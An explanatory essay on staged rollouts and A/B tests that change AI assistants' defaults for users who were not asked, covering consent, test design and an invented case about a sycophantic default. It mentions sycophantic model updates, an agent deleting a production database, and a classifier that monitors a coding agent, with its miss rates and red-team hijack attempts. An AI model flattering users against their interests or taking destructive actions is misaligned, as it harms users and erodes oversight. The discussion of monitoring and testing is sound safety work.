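# Rolling out changed AI defaults and behaviour in stages to users who were not asked

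## What a staged rollout to live users is

A staged rollout is the release of a changed product to a growing share of its users. At each stage, the developer decides whether to continue, pause or withdraw the change. The method suits AI chat assistants because the model runs on the developer's servers. When OpenAI changes the model behind ChatGPT, for example, users get answers from the new version without installing anything. A rollout often includes an A/B test, an experiment in which software randomly assigns users to the old or new version so that the developer can compare the results. Users in the test have usually accepted general terms of service, but the developer usually hasn't told them about the test.

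Web companies made the practice routine long before ChatGPT. In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) counted more than 5,000 experiments a year at LinkedIn alone and described releasing changes to gradually larger groups of users as standard across the industry. OpenAI already relied on the experimentation company Statsig when it announced in September 2025 that it was buying the firm (OpenAI, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). SiliconANGLE reported a price of $1.1 billion (*OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B*, 2025).

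### What a developer can change

The deepest change is to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of the model's launch, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Each update could combine many small adjustments that OpenAI had first tested separately. The model kept the same name throughout.

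A developer can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, without changing the weights. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company did this in January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Changing a system prompt takes far less work than changing the weights, and the new text also precedes conversations it was not written for.

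Some products contain several models and a router, a program that picks one of them for each request. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes such a product, with a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as which answers users prefer and when they switch models by hand, so the same question can later go to a different model even if the models themselves haven't changed.

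Reasoning effort is the amount of work a model does on a question before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, including the standard one, because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. The same update lowered a third setting, Extended, by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on February 4. People who had deliberately picked the longer setting got less reasoning than they had chosen for more than three weeks. (Anthropic has likewise lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool, Claude Code.)

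Agents are assistants that can act as well as answer, for example by sending messages, editing files or running programs. Permission settings determine what an agent may do without asking the user first. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users can define what its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, do on their own. But any setting the user doesn't change stays as the developer set it.

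Safety filters are separate programs that check prompts or replies and flag or block some of them. A developer can tighten or loosen a filter without changing the model, and a change to the model can alter how often the filters flag or block content. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that was meant to improve the length of its replies. Within a week the company was withdrawing it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

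A user can rarely tell which of these layers has changed. Curt answers may come from new weights, a new line in the system prompt, a router that now sends more requests to the fast model, or a cut in thinking time.

### Why a default matters more than an option

A default is the model, setting or behaviour that a user gets without choosing it. An option reaches only users who know it exists, understand what it does and take the trouble to select it.

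The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 illustrates the difference. Until then, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to select one. Afterwards, the router could send a question to one automatically. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison commented that very few people had ever used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o. The figures compare two periods rather than two randomly assigned groups, and OpenAI changed the models at the same time as the default, so they cannot isolate the router's effect. But it is hard to attribute a sevenfold rise among free users to their own choices.

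About four months later, OpenAI changed the default again. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan went back to the fast GPT-5.2 Instant and had to select reasoning by hand. OpenAI cited user feedback, but an unnamed source said the reason was that slow answers had reduced the number of daily users. The change affected hundreds of millions of people. As part of the change, OpenAI also stopped automatically sending conversations that showed signs of distress to models it had prepared for them. OpenAI responded that the new default model scored better on safety tests.

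### How the software places a user in an arm

A staged rollout begins with a feature flag, a switch in the product's code that engineers can set from a control panel without shipping new code. The flag can be set to a percentage of users instead of on or off. The software then determines whether each user falls within that percentage.

Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* sets out a typical procedure. The software takes the user's identifier and combines it with a salt, a string of characters that belongs to this one flag or experiment. It puts the two through SHA-256, a hash function, which turns any text into a very large number that bears no visible relation to the text. It divides that number by 10,000 and keeps the remainder:

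bucket = SHA-256(salt + identifier) mod 10,000

The remainder is the user's bucket. If engineers set a flag to 30%, users in the first 30% of buckets get the change, as Tyler VanHaren explains on Statsig's site. The developers of the AI search on RedNote, a Chinese social platform, used a similar method. They hashed user identifiers and gave each experimental group 10% of live traffic, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026).

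Because the same inputs always produce the same bucket, the software doesn't need to store a list of who is in which group, and users don't switch versions from one message to the next. Widening a flag from 1% to 5% adds new users and keeps the original ones. If a developer takes a flag from 50% to zero and back to 50% under the same rule, the same half of users gets the change again. Using a different salt for each experiment keeps their groups independent. With one shared salt, users in the lowest buckets would get every risky release first.

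An A/B test divides users into a treatment arm, which gets the change, and a control arm, which does not. A user assigned to the treatment arm may never reach the part of the product that has changed, so the software logs an exposure only when the code checks the flag for that user. Xu and colleagues report that in 60% of LinkedIn's experiments, fewer than a tenth of the site's active users were exposed.

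Analysts then compare the average of some outcome in each arm, such as the share of replies that users rate with a thumbs-up. Because users were assigned at random, the arms should otherwise be alike, so a difference larger than chance would plausibly produce is evidence that the change caused it. Developers usually also watch guardrail metrics, which must not get worse if the change is to proceed, whatever the main metric shows.

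If the numbers are acceptable, engineers raise the percentage and the cycle repeats. At LinkedIn, an experiment took an average of four stages to reach everyone, at about six days a stage. Some teams then keep a holdout, a small group that stays on the old version for a month or more, to find out whether the effect lasts. If the numbers are bad, engineers do a rollback: they set the flag to zero, which sends every affected user's next request to the earlier version. A rollback is quick only while the earlier version is still running, so developers who want that option must maintain two versions at once.

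### Limiting damage and learning what a change causes

The same flag can serve two purposes, which people often confuse. It can limit damage, because if the new version is faulty, few people encounter the fault before the developer withdraws it. It can also help the developer learn what effects the change has, which is the purpose of an A/B test.

When a staged rollout is meant to limit damage, the first users need not be a random sample. They may be the company's own employees or people in one region, two strategies described in *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site. (Engineers call such a small first stage a "canary release", after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.) An experiment cannot use employees this way, because they differ from other users in too many respects for the comparison to mean much. A canary stage should also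 reveal a fault within minutes or hours, while an A/B test may need days to collect enough data, and the article advises keeping the two separate. Engineers at Google distinguish the two less sharply in *Canarying Releases*, where they describe canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process", since someone compares the small part of the service that has the change with the large part that does not.

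Xu and colleagues resolve this by giving each stage its own job. The small early stages exist to contain risk, and nobody should expect a precise measurement from them. The measurement belongs to the stage with the most statistical power, which for one treatment and one control is an even split. If a fraction *q* of the users in the experiment gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference (roughly, how far chance can throw it off) is proportional to

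1 / (*q*(1 − *q*))

This is smallest, at 4, when *q* is one half. When *q* is 5%, it is about 21, so the margin of error is more than twice as wide for the same total number of users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) similarly divides the rollout in two. Its ramping algorithm widens exposure as fast as a preset level of risk allows, but only up to 50%, and leaves the step to 100% to a separate calculation.

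The LinkedIn paper criticises staff who keep a change at 5% of users for weeks while they wait for a significant result. For a chat assistant, I think it is more dangerous to treat a quiet early stage as evidence that the change is harmless.

 A crash shows up among a few thousand people within the hour. A slow shift in whose advice people trust does not.

Two studies at Meta tested models on live users almost purely to learn from the results. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to three variants of one model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted heart reactions. Each variant answered at least a million prompts. The moderate variant drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive one drew 28% more. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, ran seven-day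 tests of eight successive models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and seven raised engagement.

A week may be too short to answer some questions, because users of a chat assistant adjust to the model they know. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), people learn not to ask for what the old model does badly, so someone moved to a better model may keep making the same kinds of requests and never find the improvement. The arms are still comparable, but the test measures how the new model performs for users whose habits were formed by the old one.

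### Where the live test comes in OpenAI's review

OpenAI published its review sequence in May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The sequence begins with offline evaluations, which test the change on stored or constructed prompts without exposing live users to it. OpenAI uses them to check mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness.

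Experts inside the company then spend time talking to the new model and compare its behaviour with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should act. Safety evaluations cover direct harm by malicious users and answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. In May 2025 these evaluations could block a launch, whereas OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

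OpenAI runs an A/B test with what it calls a small number of users only after a candidate has passed these checks and looks like an improvement. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. This is when ordinary users first meet the new model, and OpenAI does not mention notifying them in its description of the process. The company argues that this step is needed because evaluations cannot anticipate every problem, and real use helps reveal subtle ones such as a change of tone.

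### What "not asked" means

Companies and their critics can both describe the same users as having agreed or not agreed, because four different things pass for agreement.

The weakest form of consent is acceptance of general terms. A person accepts them once, usually when opening an account, before either side knows what any particular test will involve. The terms then cover whatever the developer later does within them.

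Notice is information that something has changed or will change. ChatGPT's release notes contain many examples. An October 2026 entry describes locked chats as "rolling out gradually", so readers learn that the rollout is staged but not whether they have the feature yet. Another entry from that month, on a Codex feature that suggests the user's next message, states that suggestions are on by default and identifies the switch that turns them off. Users can therefore opt out, but they still have to find the switch. OpenAI gave no advance notice of the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle.

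Consent to a particular test requires more from the developer. Before giving someone the new version, the developer tells them what it wants to compare and what might go wrong, and they can refuse and stay on the old version.

Volunteers offer to test a change. In May 2025 OpenAI said it planned, in some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase for people interested in giving direct feedback before launch. These people know they are taking part in a test, but they are not a random sample of users, so a change that pleases them may not suit the rest.

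A user counts as not asked when she had no chance to accept or refuse the particular change or test before it began to affect her. This applies even if she accepted the terms, read the release notes and found the off switch a week later. It also applies to people in the control arm, whose version does not change but whose behaviour the developer uses as the standard of comparison.

### An invented case

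Suppose a chat assistant has 10 million weekly users, and its maker is considering a new default that makes it side more readily with the user in personal disputes. A man writes that his sister has refused to lend him money and asks whether he is right to be angry. The assistant currently asks what reasons she gave, but under the new default it would tell him that his anger is justified. The maker could make this change with a sentence in the system prompt or with a round of training, and the man would see no difference.

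The maker decides on a 1% test. One hash selects 100,000 users for the experiment, and a second hash, with its own salt, splits them into two arms of 50,000. The treatment arm gets the new default, while the control arm and the other 9.9 million users keep the old one. Fewer than 50,000 people will get a different answer, since not everyone in the treatment arm brings a quarrel to the assistant in a given week. All 100,000 accepted the terms of service when they signed up, but the maker has told none of them about the test. If the sister has never used the assistant, she is in neither arm.

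## Choosing between a written rule, a test without users and a live release

The maker in the invented case went straight to a 1% test to decide whether the assistant should side with the man against his sister. It could instead have written a rule for how the assistant should behave in a family quarrel and trained the model to follow it. Or it could have tried the new default on stored conversations, staff, volunteers, paid testers or simulated users, without exposing anyone who had not agreed to take part.

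The right choice depends on what the maker doesn't know. If people inside the company disagree about how the assistant should handle a quarrel, data won't settle it, and someone has to write a rule. If they agree on the aim but don't know whether the model achieves it, they need a test, which has to involve users who weren't asked only if nobody else can supply the answer.

### What a written rule offers

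OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the specification's hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from its defaults, which apply when nobody has stated a preference. The model may change its default tone if the way someone writes suggests they prefer another, but it should depart from its defaults of truthfulness or objectivity only when explicitly instructed.

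Written defaults let people know what to expect without writing their own instructions. They also make the developer accountable. OpenAI argues that a public target helps outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. If the rule requires the assistant to ask for the sister's reasons and it doesn't, the man can point to the text, whereas without a rule he could only report that he disliked the answer. Publication also constrains the company, which has to change the document openly if it wants the model to behave differently, a step that an A/B test doesn't require.

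The Model Spec nearly settles the invented case. Its guidance on conflicts between warmth and honesty is that the assistant should be polite but avoid white lies that amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interest. A company that took this seriously would have to reject a default that calls the man's anger justified before the assistant knows why his sister refused, and it could decide this without exposing any users to the default.

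Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's constitution*, the document that sets out the intended character of Anthropic's Claude models, acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent, make violations easier to identify and make the model harder to manipulate. But rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and a model that follows them rigidly can then do harm. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, credits the constitution with a real contribution to transparency, although many parts of it state broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. Users with a complaint will find it harder to show that a company has breached a broad principle.

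### Where written rules run out

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill the gaps. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which an assistant could not fully serve both values. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

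Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores across models for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

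That figure doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations fall into a gap, because the researchers built the scenarios to force conflicts. Models from different companies also learn from different documents, so they may disagree even when no document is at fault. The comparison among five OpenAI models, which share one specification, is better evidence. Three language models judged whether each answer complied with that specification, the Model Spec. All five models failed in 1.1% of a random sample of the scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly. When five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them, and Zhang and colleagues did find principles that contradict each other among these cases.

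The judges also interpreted the rules differently, which was much of the reason any two of them reached the same verdict only about 70% of the time. A developer can fix unclear wording without involving users, by adding a definition or an example.

A model may not follow even a clear rule. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind its Model Spec, or teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and that real use includes situations no training process covers. The company has released a set of test scenarios, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a measure of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Such tests matter because a written rule can't show whether a model breaks it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but no deployment test tracked it.

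When writing a rule, a developer can ask people about a default before applying it to them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies for a revision of the Model Spec, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI admitted that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### Stored conversations, staff, volunteers and paid testers

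In a replay, the developer takes a recorded conversation, removes the old model's answer and has the new model respond to the same message. No user receives the new answer, so no user can act on it, though the people in the recordings may still object to this use of their words. The developer can quickly learn how often the new default endorses an accusation that the old one would have questioned. A replay cannot show what would happen next, because the user's next message in the recording responds to the old answer.

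Staff can provide the reactions missing from a test without users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built to work unattended for long periods exposed failures that evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring. Before restoring access, it replayed some of the earlier sessions with the new safeguards in place. The replay was an imperfect test because the model doesn't misbehave in the same way each time.

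Employees are a poor guide to how other people will react to a change in an assistant's manner. Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT A/B*, interviewed six practitioners who regularly run large A/B tests, and some of them described feedback from colleagues as biased and too limited to guide a design. People who build chat assistants can recognise flattery from a model, but a user with a grievance may not.

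Volunteers, such as those OpenAI planned to recruit for its "alpha" phase, come closer to ordinary users. If a developer randomly assigns them to two versions, the comparison is sound for volunteers, though not necessarily for everyone else. Comparing volunteers with people who declined is less reliable, because the two groups differed before the test.

A developer can recruit paid testers who resemble its users, tell them the risks, and put them in a setting where a dangerous choice has no consequences. The drawback is that the setting is artificial. A tester who acts out a quarrel with an imaginary sister has no real relationship at stake.

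### What simulated users can establish

Language models can also simulate users in a test. Simulated users cost little, never tire and cannot be harmed. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who work at Spotify, asked when such a test gives the right answer about humans.

Let *W* be the version a person gets, *X* what the experimenter knows about that person beforehand, *Y* the human outcome and *Y\** the outcome that the language model produces in its place. The simulated outcome need not match the human one in size. Two weaker conditions suffice. The first, surrogacy, is

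*Y* ⊥ *W* | *X*, *Y\**

Under the first condition, once the experimenter knows *X* and *Y\**, learning which version the person received adds no information about the human outcome. Any effect the change has on people must therefore show up in the simulation. The second condition, comparability, requires simulated and human outcomes to be related in the same way in the human data and in the new simulated sample.

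If both hold, the experimenter can use human data to learn a calibration function μ, which gives the average human outcome for each combination of *X* and *Y\**. Applying it to the simulated sample yields the effect on humans:

effect = E[μ(*X*, *Y\**) | *W* = 1] − E[μ(*X*, *Y\**) | *W* = 0]

Persson and colleagues prove that this recovers the true average effect. They also show that randomness in a language model's answers tends to shrink the estimate towards zero, and that averaging several answers for each simulated person reduces this shrinkage.

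They then tried the method on old headline tests from the website Upworthy. In 417 of them, one headline was a question and the other was not, and real readers clicked slightly less often on the questions. The language model's raw predictions got the direction right but recovered only 39% of the effect. Two flexible calibration methods raised the estimates to only about two-thirds of the human figure, though chance could explain the remaining gap.

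Calibrating a simulation requires human data, and none exist for a new kind of change. A company can check the surrogacy assumption against past experiments. A failed check refutes the assumption, but a passed check does not show that it holds for a change that works by a different route. In a computer simulation, Persson and colleagues calibrated on two older treatments and applied the result to a new one with an effect that the stand-in outcome did not capture. The estimate was off by 0.14 from a true effect of 0.72. They conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation promises the most. Long-term outcomes are even harder to estimate, because the simulated click must stand in for a human click, which must in turn stand in for whatever the company cares about a year later. The proposed default has both problems, since its main risk is what the man does to his relationship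 with his sister, which simulated ratings do not record.

Their remedy is a small human pilot, with a size *n* that minimises

expected loss = *n* × *c* + *N* × *ℓ* × Pr(error > κ)

Here *c* is the loss from exposing one person in the pilot, *N* the number of people who will get the final default, *ℓ* the expected loss per person from a wrong decision, and κ the largest error the company can tolerate. The pilot should be larger when the loss from a wrong decision is large relative to the loss from exposure, and when the change is unlike anything in the calibration data.

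Lu and colleagues sent 1,000 language-model agents to shop on Amazon, half with the usual list of search filters and half with a shorter one, while Amazon ran the same comparison on two million customers. With the usual list, humans averaged 16 actions and 6.4 searches per session, while agents averaged six actions and 1.4 searches. The researchers report that the shorter list raised purchases among both agents and humans, but their table gives human figures only for the usual list, so readers cannot compare the sizes of the two effects.

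The agents' result is also doubtful. The paper reports about 403 purchases in one arm and 414 in the other, with 500 agents in each, and a chi-square statistic of 5.51, which would be statistically significant. If each agent bought at most once, as the purchase rates suggest, those counts give a statistic of about 0.8, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. The researchers present the system as a complement to tests on real users, and it may work well for finding broken pages or comparing early drafts.

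In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested whether a language model could predict A/B test results by showing it screenshots from 330 past tests and asking which page had won. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the real winners was 0.14. On tests with a statistically significant winner, it was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. When the model's votes were unanimous, a repeat run gave the same verdict in all 31 overlapping tests, but the unanimous verdicts in that sample were no more accurate than chance. A simulation can therefore give a stable answer that is wrong. Dooskin wrote the paper for Squoosh, a company that sells this kind of prediction, and the result is easier to believe because it went against the company's commercial interest.

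### The case for learning from real use

OpenAI calls gradual release combined with learning "iterative deployment." *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, gives the fullest argument for it. The company used to expect a sudden jump to very powerful AI, which meant treating present systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. In its view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because release exposes misuse that nobody predicted and gives society time to adapt.

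OpenAI cites GPT-2, a text generator it announced in 2019, as an example of its earlier caution. Fearing malicious use, the company published only a small version in February, then larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, the former policy lead, rejected OpenAI's later account of this episode. Brundage held that GPT-2 had warranted the caution and that its release was itself an example of iterative deployment.

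His reading fits the events, since OpenAI released a little, watched and then released more. But people had to choose to download GPT-2, whereas a changed default in a chat assistant reaches users who were not asked. OpenAI also could not take back a published model, so each stage needed enough evidence to justify a permanent step. A developer that changes a default on its own servers can return to the old one.

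OpenAI's strongest point is still that tests before release cannot anticipate every behaviour. But the evidence it gave for this in July 2026 came from limited use by its own staff. That evidence supports small, monitored releases that can be stopped, but it doesn't settle whether the first people exposed should be customers who don't know about the release. OpenAI itself says it may restrict a model to controlled settings or trusted users where risks become unacceptable.

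### Why measurement cannot replace a rule

A supporter of live testing might answer that specifications are a committee's guesses about what users want, and that the developer should find out by releasing both versions in an A/B test and then keep the better one.

Before a test can show which of two versions is better, someone has to choose how to measure success, and that choice is a rule about how the assistant should behave. Suppose the maker picks thumbs-up ratings, and an angry user gives the new default a thumbs-up because it tells him he is right. Across 50,000 people, the new default could win easily. The test would have measured how much people like agreement, and the maker would have decided, without writing it down, that the assistant's purpose is to agree with them.

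A specification can limit this choice in advance. OpenAI says its Model Spec commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A team bound by that commitment could not approve a default just because people chatted longer.

People who write rules can still learn a great deal from measurement. OpenAI, for example, revises the Model Spec when deployment reveals edge cases and confusions. A developer can write a rule, release cautiously, find a case the rule handles badly, and amend the text. But it must write the rule first, because without one it could not recognise a bad result.

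Any live test therefore needs a written hypothesis, limits and a stopping rule before it starts. Suppose the maker drops its original proposal and tries a milder one, in which the assistant first acknowledges that a refusal hurts and then asks what reasons the sister gave. The hypothesis might be that more people will answer the question instead of abandoning the conversation. The limit would be that the assistant endorses accusations before hearing the other side no more often than the current version does. The stopping rule could be to end the test after 14 days, or immediately if reviewers find a reply that encourages a threat.

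A maker that writes down its decision rules before a test is less likely to let enthusiasm affect how it reads the result. Dooskin gives a small example. The model's most confident predictions had looked promising in earlier data, so the company fixed a decision rule and then tried them on 109 new tests. They scored slightly below chance. Because only 33 predictions qualified, the rule required a verdict of "inconclusive", and the company could neither promote the result nor explain it away.

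### Van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology early on, when they don't know its social effects, but by the time they know them, society depends on the technology and change is hard. One response is to try harder to anticipate the effects, which resembles writing a specification. Another is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens, and correct it. Van de Poel traces this second approach to the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom.

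Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. A bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, and neither is a new button colour in a chat assistant. A default that makes the assistant take sides in thousands of family quarrels probably is. Releasing an experimental technology is a social experiment even if nobody calls it one, and van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions for doing it responsibly.

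Seven of them aim to prevent harm. The experimenters should

- have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits;
- monitor data and risks while protecting privacy;
- be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment;
- contain the risks as far as is reasonable;
- scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more;
- keep the set-up flexible, so that nobody gets locked into the technology;
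- avoid experiments that undermine resilience, the capacity to cope with surprises.

Two more conditions concern benefit and responsibility. It must be reasonable to expect some social good from the experiment, and it must be clear who sets it up, monitors it and stops it. Another four protect autonomy. The experimenters must inform the subjects, a democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment, and the subjects must be able to influence it and to withdraw. The remaining three concern justice. Vulnerable people must be excluded, get extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology; hazards and benefits must be shared fairly; and any harm must be reversible or, if it is not, be compensated.

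The maker's 1% test meets the conditions that a feature flag can satisfy. It is small, it can grow in steps, and an engineer can stop it within minutes. It fails the first condition because the maker could have learned most of what it wanted to know from a written rule and a replay. It also fails on autonomy, since users can't withdraw from a test they haven't heard of.

Van de Poel does not include individual informed consent among the sixteen conditions. He objects that experimenters often cannot identify everyone a technology affects, that consent would let one person veto benefits to all, and that nobody can disclose risks that are still unknown. The first two objections are much weaker here because a chat company knows its account holders and could leave anyone who refuses on the old version without stopping the release to everyone else. Both objections still apply to the sister, who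 has no account.

He offers the conditions as a framework for argument and warns against treating them as a checklist. Each is an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override. A maker that fails to meet several of them should therefore give a reason for each, and curiosity about what would happen is a weak reason.

### Effects that a staged release can and cannot catch

A staged release limits damage only if the problem appears among the first few users, someone notices it, and withdrawal puts it right.

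A staged release is often the best method available for catching faults such as slow answers or unwanted changes in format, because no laboratory test reproduces the variety of real requests. If a new default doubles the waiting time, for example, thousands of people experience the delay on the first day, the servers record it, and a rollback fixes it.

A test on a small group can miss rare harms because the group may contain no cases. It also misses delayed harms that appear after it ends. For example, a run of sympathetic answers might persuade a user to stop speaking to a relative, but the break may come months after a 14-day test has closed with good ratings, and the user may never connect it with the assistant. The developer may detect irreversible harms but be unable to undo them, since a rollback doesn't retract a message that a user has already sent to a relative.

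When a harm may be rare, delayed or irreversible, the developer needs to gather most of the evidence before release, from people who have agreed to take part or from test environments where no real damage is possible. A staged release is still useful as a second safeguard. Anthropic faced this situation with its coding agent in 2026, because rolling back an agent does not restore a production database it has deleted.

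### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code writes and runs programs for developers. By default, it used to ask for approval before individual actions. In auto mode, a separate automated check called a classifier reviews each action, lets safe ones proceed and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

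Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company wanted the change because users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspected that many users had stopped reading the prompts. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

To test the suspicion, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran when a tester approved the prompt.

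The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that testers had approved, testers blocked six that the classifier would have allowed, and neither caught the remaining 110. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

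The data are the company's own, and it published them to support a change it wanted to make. The testers also worked outside their own projects. A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully, so 13.6% may understate real vigilance. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Neither bias seems likely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

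The catch rate does not account for how often dangerous commands arise. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work for longer without interruption, and an agent that does more has more chances to do something dangerous. At the study's rates, humans missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so such commands would have to become almost eight times as frequent before auto mode let more through than human review. The study did not test whether this wide margin holds in practice.

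Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of users. Such differences may also partly explain the company's report that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more code changes.

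Outside firms contributed some evidence. Apollo Research, a safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode through malicious text, and none succeeded. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant approval requests wear people down and that auto mode improves on them, but noted that the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation.

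Anthropic then released the change by type of customer. Auto mode had been optional for customers, and Anthropic had made it the default for its own staff. On August 7, 2026, it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Users who had never set a default would see a notice in the product, those who had set a different one might get a single prompt asking whether to switch, and anyone could change modes with a keystroke. For Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, auto mode stayed optional at first so that administrators could review it. Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month, after notifying Enterprise administrators. In an update dated October 22, it said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that it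 would email Enterprise administrators before their organisations changed.

Anthropic's sequence is much easier to defend than the maker's secret 1% test. The company gathered evidence from people who had agreed to take part, told users about the change and let them opt out. But the order favoured customers with administrators, who had more time to consider the change than individual subscribers, who got one week's notice. The company also learned less than it would have from random assignment. Enterprise teams differ from individual subscribers in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of auto mode, and Anthropic describes no randomly chosen group that kept the old default. Without such a group, it would be difficult to detect a gradual effect, such as developers losing the habit of checking what their agent does.

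### The choice in the invented case

The maker of the chat assistant can now split its proposal into separate questions. The original default fails the first question, so the maker has no reason to run the 1% test it designed. The milder version, which acknowledges the hurt and then asks for the sister's reasons, passes the first question, so the maker can move on to the others.

| What the maker needs to know | Method | What it does in this case |
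|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant call the man's anger justified before it knows his sister's reasons? | Written rule | Decides that it should not, publishes the rule and drops the original default |
| Does the milder version follow the rule? | Constructed prompts, and replay of conversations from people who allow that use | Counts replies that endorse an accusation too early, and retrains or rewrites the instructions if there are too many |
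| Which of several wordings deserves a closer look? | Simulated users | Discards drafts that fail obviously, and treats the remaining ranking as a guess |
| How do people in a real quarrel respond to it? | Informed volunteers, randomly assigned to the old or the milder version | Interviews them and revises the default before anyone else gets it |
| Does it damage relationships over months? | Longer study of consenting volunteers | Delays the wider release if early reports suggest harm, since a rollback could not repair it |
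| Do more people in the general population answer the question about the other side? | Staged release with a written hypothesis, limits and a stopping rule | Starts small, and only after the earlier checks have found no serious harm |

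## Deciding whether users must be asked

The maker plans to release the milder default in stages as its last step. It still has to decide whether to tell the people who will get it, and whether to let them refuse.

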